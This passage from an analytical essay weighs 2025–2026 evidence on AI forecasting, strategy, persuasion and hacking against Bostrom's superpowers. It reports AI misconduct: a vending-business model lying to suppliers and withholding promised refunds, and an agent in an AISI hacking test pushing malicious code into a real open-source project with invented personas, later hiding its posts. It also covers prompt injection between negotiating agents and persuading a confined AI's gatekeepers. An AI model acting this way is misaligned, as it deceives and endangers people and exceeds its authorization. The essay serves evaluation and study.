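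The benchmark doesn't cleanly separate numbers from quality, since the software allowed a model to delegate work to subagents during an attempt. It also tests both finding a proof and translating it into Lean, so a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money during the translation. One earlier proof by an OpenAI model, on another of Erdős's problems, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on. Much of this translation work can probably be divided up, as Sumner's was, so more agents might turn some of the failures into successes without better mathematical ideas.

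Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29, people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 open problems, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Conjectures that Astra had failed to settle in a handful of attempts were evidently solvable. To tell whether a better model or many more attempts made the difference, we would need to know how much computation went into each proof, including failed attempts.

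Even a conjecture that resisted every attempt by a weaker model would differ from the problems Bostrom has in mind, because a computer can check each step of a proof in Lean. A thousand copies of a model can therefore work on the conjecture without anyone having to judge their ideas. Bostrom's examples, a great novel and some kinds of strategic thinking, have no such checker, so if a thousand copies each produced a plan, someone would still have to recognize the best one.

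## Strategizing: forecasting tournaments and contests with opponents

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategizing to measure, because a forecast can eventually be compared with what happened, while no program can check a strategic plan as Lean checks a proof. Bostrom's strategizing superpower also includes planning towards distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition. A system could forecast well and still be poor at both, because a forecaster doesn't have to act on its predictions and usually has no opponent trying to make them wrong.

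Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, even an ideal forecaster should expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Skill therefore can't remove the part of the error that comes from the world's uncertainty.

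### Level with the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half the score comes from questions that a program generates from economic, conflict and other data, and half from questions on prediction markets and similar sites. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

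The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often concern novel, one-off events, while the generated questions favor a machine that can look up a lot of data.

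The institute's test found no significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. The data would also fit a modest difference in either direction. The human data are limited too, because the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the scoring code, counts 521 resolved generated questions in that round but only 57 resolved market questions, which determine half of the human score.

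The AI systems answered different questions from the people, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human performance measured at one point in the past. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute itself warns that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

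### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots answer the same questions at the same time in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest that the forecasting site Metaculus holds three times a year. New questions open every week. Bots can't win any of the $5,000 in prizes. Metaculus lets human entrants use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data center construction. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest.

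Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat entries from four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. It was also leading a separate AI-only contest, so its win is less likely to have been luck.

Leading bots generally combine existing models with a lot of automated research. GreeneiBot2, which won a Metaculus tournament for bots in spring 2026, runs several searches at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question, and combines forecasts from repeated runs. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with the startup Preseen, credits such systems mainly with speed. A model can do analysis in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster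 still thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, but has come to believe that people often use judgment because they lack time for the analysis. If so, the systems' speed is making up for the lower quality of their judgment.

The Cup also rewards persistence. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring season. It also placed 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A bot that answers every question will beat most casual entrants even if it isn't especially accurate. Liang's bot had to beat the regulars too, though they aren't necessarily the best forecasters.

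### Teams of professionals

In a stricter test, Metaculus compares ten of its professional forecasters with the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions. It combines each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means the two sides did equally well.

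| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

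The professionals finished very slightly ahead in the same season that a bot won the Cup. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten. Taking the median helps when forecasters make different mistakes, but the weaker bots added more error than they canceled. Adding members made this collective worse even though they didn't have to communicate.

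### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams, and especially for teams with simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts can't be eliminated and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

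Their prediction has narrowly held so far, but nobody has tested it as they worded it. In the Cup, bots competed against individuals, many of them casual entrants. ForecastBench has no current human team. The Metaculus professionals are the best match for a trained team, and the bots have not outperformed them. But all three contests mix geopolitics with business, science and other subjects. In spring 2026, the bot team did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the formats that best suit elections, and better on numerical ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

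Narayanan and Kapoor also set no threshold for "meaningfully." The spring comparison had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points. That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions. A fair test would put that many geopolitical questions to the best AI and to a well-equipped human team in the same season. If the prediction meant that AI would stay well behind, it has already failed, because a 20-point gap nearly closed in about a year.

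### Forecasts that a planner needs

Someone choosing between plans needs to know what would happen under each one. That requires conditional forecasts, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters.

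Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a planner. If crashes tend to follow one party's victories because that party wins when the economy is already weak, helping the other party win won't prevent a crash. The planner needs to know what the action itself would cause. Tournaments rarely test this, because only one of the alternatives happens. They also provide little evidence about planning for distant goals. The Cup covers four months, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked this rigorously.

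### Opponents who plan back

The best-known AI success against human strategists in a game of negotiation is Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so anyone can break a promise. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations, and chose its own in response. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

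Cicero's success suggests that strategizing and social manipulation are separable. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play two dozen more games with it. Cicero consistently outplayed them but was poor at deception and persuasion, and the researchers credited its wins to better tactics. It could do nothing except play Diplomacy.

General language models have since played many strategic games, mostly against one another. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains hidden or misleading instructions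 for the other. This is closer to hacking than to bargaining, and it would not work on a person.

Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence*. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4 won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini 3 Flash won four. But GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Skill at this game evidently depended on the rules, and 12 games per model are too few for a reliable ranking.

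At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. A model can win a simulation with a plan that would be disastrous for any real government, so the win rates measure strategic judgment only as far as the rules reflect what a state would want. Contests between models also produce a winner however badly all the models play, so they can show which model is better but not whether any of them could outwit people. Cicero is still better evidence on that question, although it is much older and covers only one game.

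### Running a business for a year

To pursue a distant goal, a system must remember what it is doing and recover from its own mistakes. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs tested this in *Vending-Bench* (2025), which gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model has to order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while one person finished with $844 in a single attempt. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with $476.

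The models understood each step of the work but failed when a small misunderstanding grew. A model would assume a delivery had arrived because the expected date had come, try to stock goods it didn't have, and then get sidetracked. In one run, a model decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

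Real customers caused different problems. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. Employees talked the model into giving discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money.

Later models stayed on task for longer. Andon Labs' second version of the test, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. GPT-5.1 did worse because it trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid a firm that had closed. Opus 4.6 increased its profits partly by promising refunds it never sent and by lying to suppliers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are a better guide to the ways long-term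 plans fail than to how often they fail now.

Fantasy football, in which people manage imaginary teams of real footballers, allows a more recent comparison with humans. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) reports Reuters' analysis of seven teams that followed chatbots' instructions for the first eight rounds of the 2026–27 season. The teams averaged 499 points, close to the human average of 502 but about 75 below the top 1,000 managers. They were as disciplined about transfers as the best managers but worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double. Managers can't obstruct one another, so the game tests planning under uncertainty more than the ability to counter an opponent.

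### How far anyone can see

Better planning may eventually run into a limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the initial error, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ (unrelated to the exponent in the growth models) is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at t = ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ. Because of the logarithm, even a huge improvement in measurement keeps the forecast useful for only a fixed amount of time longer.

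In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts calculates how quickly the ball's path becomes unpredictable. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as a bumper. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because thinking can't supply the missing information about the ball. The atmosphere is also chaotic, and weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days.

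It is less clear how much of politics resembles pinball. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, so regular forecasters were far from the limit of what can be predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that the best people are near that limit. The bots have reached almost exactly the professionals' level, which we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but also if the bots are still improving and only passing through that level. If the bots stay there for several years while the underlying models keep improving, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger.

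A strategist with limited foresight may still gain a great deal if it forecasts slightly better than its rivals. Suppose a market prices an event at 50% and a trader knows the true chance is 55%. The trader's expected Brier score is 0.2475 against the market's 0.25, a difference that few tournaments could detect. But if the trader stakes a tenth of its current money on each of a thousand separate bets like this, it typically ends with about 150 times its starting sum.

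Two results suggest that AI forecasters can already make this conversion. One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what people usually earn with such tools. The startup FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Cup, gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September.

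The calculation depends on many small bets, so that no single failure is ruinous, but a plan to seize power might get only one attempt. A strategist can partly make up for poor foresight by choosing plans that work in many possible futures and correcting them often. A pinball player does something similar, using the flippers without knowing where the ball will be in 12 bounces. But each correction takes time, and rivals can respond to it.

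The advantage also lasts only while others lack it. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary traders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Once most of the money in a market follows similar forecasts, the price will already reflect the information available to any one of those systems.

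## Social manipulation: experiments on persuasion

Cicero beat people at Diplomacy although it was poor at persuading them. Later language models persuade much better, and researchers have tested them against experienced human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people were the audience. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI.

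In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between a group's final ratings and the control group's, after adjusting for initial ratings.

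To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public, and the best 87 went on to compete with AI. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

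| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

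Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individual people who could match the AI. The most persuasive, a debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points. Most persuaders had fewer than 20 conversations in an experiment, so the statistical model pulled each person's estimate towards the average for their group. Without this adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than would be expected by chance. The researchers did not find an exceptional human persuader who could match the AI, though one may still exist.

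The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave were more generous. The three-to-one ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

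### Why the AI won

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on opinion rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

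Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This looks like an advantage of speed, in Bostrom's terms. The AI argued about as well per message as a well-prepared champion, and it won by making far more arguments in the same conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limit. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. The number of claims is the most likely explanation, but the experiment did not isolate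 its effect. The correlation is between group averages, and the limit changed the length and timing of messages as well as their content.

The chat software probably increased the AI's lead. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. The debaters had to retype prepared material, whereas a real campaign worker could paste in a page of evidence. Speech might favor people because the AI's average message would take about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, and few listeners would put up with that.

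### How long the effect lasted

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time.

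An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, discussed below, found that 36% to 42% of an AI's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, about 1% of it would have remained after five months. The 2026 figure is about 14%, so a small part of the change may last even though most of it fades quickly. This comparison is rough because the models and issues were different.

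Repetition could make up for some of the fading. Suppose an AI talks to someone every month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift then levels off at 12.9/(1 − 0.4), or 21.5 points, just after each conversation, and falls to about nine points just before the next. This assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who were fairly favorable, perhaps because the favorable group had less room to move.

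### Model size, training, prompting and personalization

Whether persuasive ability comes with general capability is a separate question from whether AI is more persuasive than people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, using a design that could vary one influence at a time.

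To study the effect of size, the researchers gave the same training in conversation to open models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Any remaining difference between the models should then come from their size and the amount of text they had learned from, which the researchers combined into one measure of computation.

The researchers tested two methods of training for persuasion on a small and a large open model. In one, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on another 56,283 conversations, predicted how much each would change the person's mind. The persuader then sent the reply with the highest prediction. They also assigned each conversation one of eight prompts at random, and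 gave some models information about the participant's views and background.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, same conversational training | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant |
| Choosing the most promising reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
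| Prompt to give facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness increases slowly with model size. By these estimates, choosing among an open model's replies made it more persuasive by as much as an 18-fold increase in computation would. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but their persuasiveness differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Among the commercial models, size had no reliable effect. The later GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

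Some of the gain evidently comes from ordinary improvements. The researchers used GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it, without training it to persuade, though outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed between the two dates. A model can therefore become more persuasive as a by-product of other work, and it can also be deliberately trained on records of what changed people's minds. Neither requires the model to get better at everything else.

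In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models can match the persuasiveness of massive proprietary ones after fine-tuning. The small model improved from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. But imitation, the method that changed the small model itself, achieved almost nothing. The gain came from using a version of GPT-4o to select the small model's replies, which makes the result less surprising than if the small model had matched GPT-4o alone.

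The selection method is an early example of an advantage that *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Burtell and Woodside, had predicted: an AI can draft many answers and use the best. The adviser still needed tens of thousands of conversations with real people to turn its general ability into persuasion, because the model could not learn from its other training exactly how a particular reply would affect an audience.

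The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of influences would move opinion by 15.9 points. The newer models in the 2026 experiments moved opinion by about 13 points using only the facts-and-evidence prompt. The issues and participants differed, but persuasiveness does not seem to have risen in a year as steeply as performance in mathematics or programming. People's opinions may be hard to move much further in 14 minutes.

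### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had another model check 466,769 AI claims from their 2025 experiments against the web, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were reasonable. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The prompt to use facts reduced accuracy for the most persuasive models. With that prompt, 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

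The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 or 30 supporting claims probably runs out of good ones and starts including false ones.

In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or invented things. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An honest persuader therefore has little advantage in a single conversation of this kind, although a false claim could still backfire if the listener has time to check it or meets the same persuader again.

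### From average opinions to gatekeepers

Social manipulation in Bostrom's Table 8 involves more than shifting average opinion, since its targets include a confined AI's gatekeepers and whole states. The people in these experiments volunteered for a paid survey and lost nothing by changing their answer on a policy question. A gatekeeper could lose their job by giving in, has instructions to refuse, and can end the conversation or ask a colleague.

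Opinions closer to a real decision also seem harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Voters have usually already heard a lot about presidential candidates, whereas many participants in the British experiments may have thought little about the policy in question.

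An average success rate also doesn't show how likely an AI is to get a particular decision. Suppose, generously, that an AI could win over any guard with the 48% success rate it had with opponents of a policy, and that each guard decides independently. If any one of five guards can open the door, the chance that it opens is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96%. If all five must agree, the chance is 0.48⁵, or 2.5%. An organization can therefore be much harder to persuade than its members if its rules require several people to agree and those people don't simply follow one another.

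An AI that beats the best individual persuader could also still have far less influence than everyone else who is trying to persuade combined. Based on the averages from the experiments, 10,000 ordinary volunteers who each hold one conversation would move opinion more than three times as much in total as an AI that holds 1,000. The AI could make up the difference by running more copies. A system that ran 10,000 conversations at once could complete as many in 14 minutes as a typical canvasser in the study had held in a career.

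It would still need 10,000 people willing to talk. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reaching an audience may matter more than skill. Established persuaders such as newspapers, parties and churches already have audiences. The experiments did not test the advantage that friends and doctors have, because all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to.

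The experiments also had no opponent arguing the other side. If opposing effects simply subtract, an AI that moves someone 13 points and a debater who moves them back eight produce a net shift of five points. Two equally persuasive AIs on opposite sides would produce no net shift. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the AIs, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A single AI far ahead of every other system would have no equally persuasive opponent, but the leading companies' models have so far been fairly close in ability.

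### The open-source maintainer

In July 2026, a hacking test unintentionally led an AI agent to try to persuade someone who had a reason to refuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes the test, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In one run, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

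The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking. It had not forbidden the agent to approach people. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe the challenge could not be solved within the rules. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

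The agent had a technical problem and tried to get past an obstacle through social manipulation instead of technical skill, much as Bostrom's table suggests a confined AI might. It also invented supporters, a tactic that the persuasion experiments did not include and that lets one system pose as a group that agrees. But a maintainer can inspect the code to judge whether it is safe, however many accounts recommend it. Participants in the political experiments had no equally direct way to check what they were reading.

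One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most of them came from this line of activity. An agent that can write to thousands of projects needs only one careless maintainer, so even a low success rate could matter.

### Acting against one's own interests

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI clearly outperformed the trained debaters and canvassers, but the prediction has failed only if the AI persuaded people to act against their own interests.

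Changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus comes closer, because the donor ends up with less money. If "interests" means money alone, AI has already beaten trained people by about three to one at persuading others to act against their interests. But many people want to help children and are glad to have given, so a small gift to a well-known charity is a poor example of self-harm. Narayanan and Kapoor presumably had in mind something more like a guard who releases a dangerous system.

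In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers told an AI to manipulate people and recorded what those people did with money. The AI had a clear effect on financial choices, with a ratio of 1.52 relative to the control group (95% interval 1.28 to 1.81), where 1 would mean no effect. The ratios for public policy and health were 1.25 and 1.16, and neither was clearly different from 1. This suggests that success in one domain may not carry over to another. But a comparison with a control group can't show whether a trained human manipulator would have done better or worse than the AI.

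The maintainer's refusal fits the prediction, but no trained person tried the same thing on the same maintainer. In a direct test, participants would receive a sum of money and be told plainly that they keep it only if they refuse a request. Both AI and experienced human persuaders would then try to get them to agree to the request. Raising the sum would show whether AI's lead shrinks as people have more to lose.

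## Hacking: simulated network attacks and the part played by defenders

The agent that lobbied the open-source maintainer was taking a hacking test. Hacking tests are easier to score than persuasion tests, because an agent either gains control of a computer or fails to. But Bostrom measures a hacker against computer security experts, and in most of these tests no expert is defending the network.

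### Thirty-two steps and no defenders

AISI, which ran that test, also has agents attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An agent starts with access to the network and has to survey it, then work towards complete control. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Unlike the many hacking exercises that test one skill at a time, this one requires the agent to combine skills and sustain a plan, so the score partly measures persistence.

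The conditions favor the attacker. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the network has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished the attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 later also finished three times, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both averages were close to 32.

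Counting finished attacks makes this progress look more sudden than counting steps does, because a fairly small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of attacks a model finishes. If an agent succeeded at each step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, it would finish 3% of its attacks. At 99% per step, it would finish 72%.

AI agents also make more progress in simulated attacks when they can use more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released over 18 months, finds that each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of leveling off. Attackers and defenders can therefore both turn money into hacking ability quite directly, by paying for more computation.

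### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted route to the goal. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two had succeeded.

| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
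|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The agents received a goal and no hints. They formed hypotheses about how the protections worked, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successes took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, while the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra were 15.4 hours and $168.

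Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but still no security team. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and turned off one of the network's defenses for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, which it described as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

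The difference in speed would have mattered if a security team had been defending the network. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour of activity. A 42.6-hour attack would then go unnoticed 11% of the time, and a 15.4-hour attack 45% of the time. Both models have perfect scores on the undefended network, but the faster one would succeed about four times as often against such a team. The 5% is invented, and nobody has yet published the real figure for agents like these. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, though he thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies' networks unaided.

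### Ahead of the trend

AISI estimates the pace of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks. It works out how long a human expert would need for each, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

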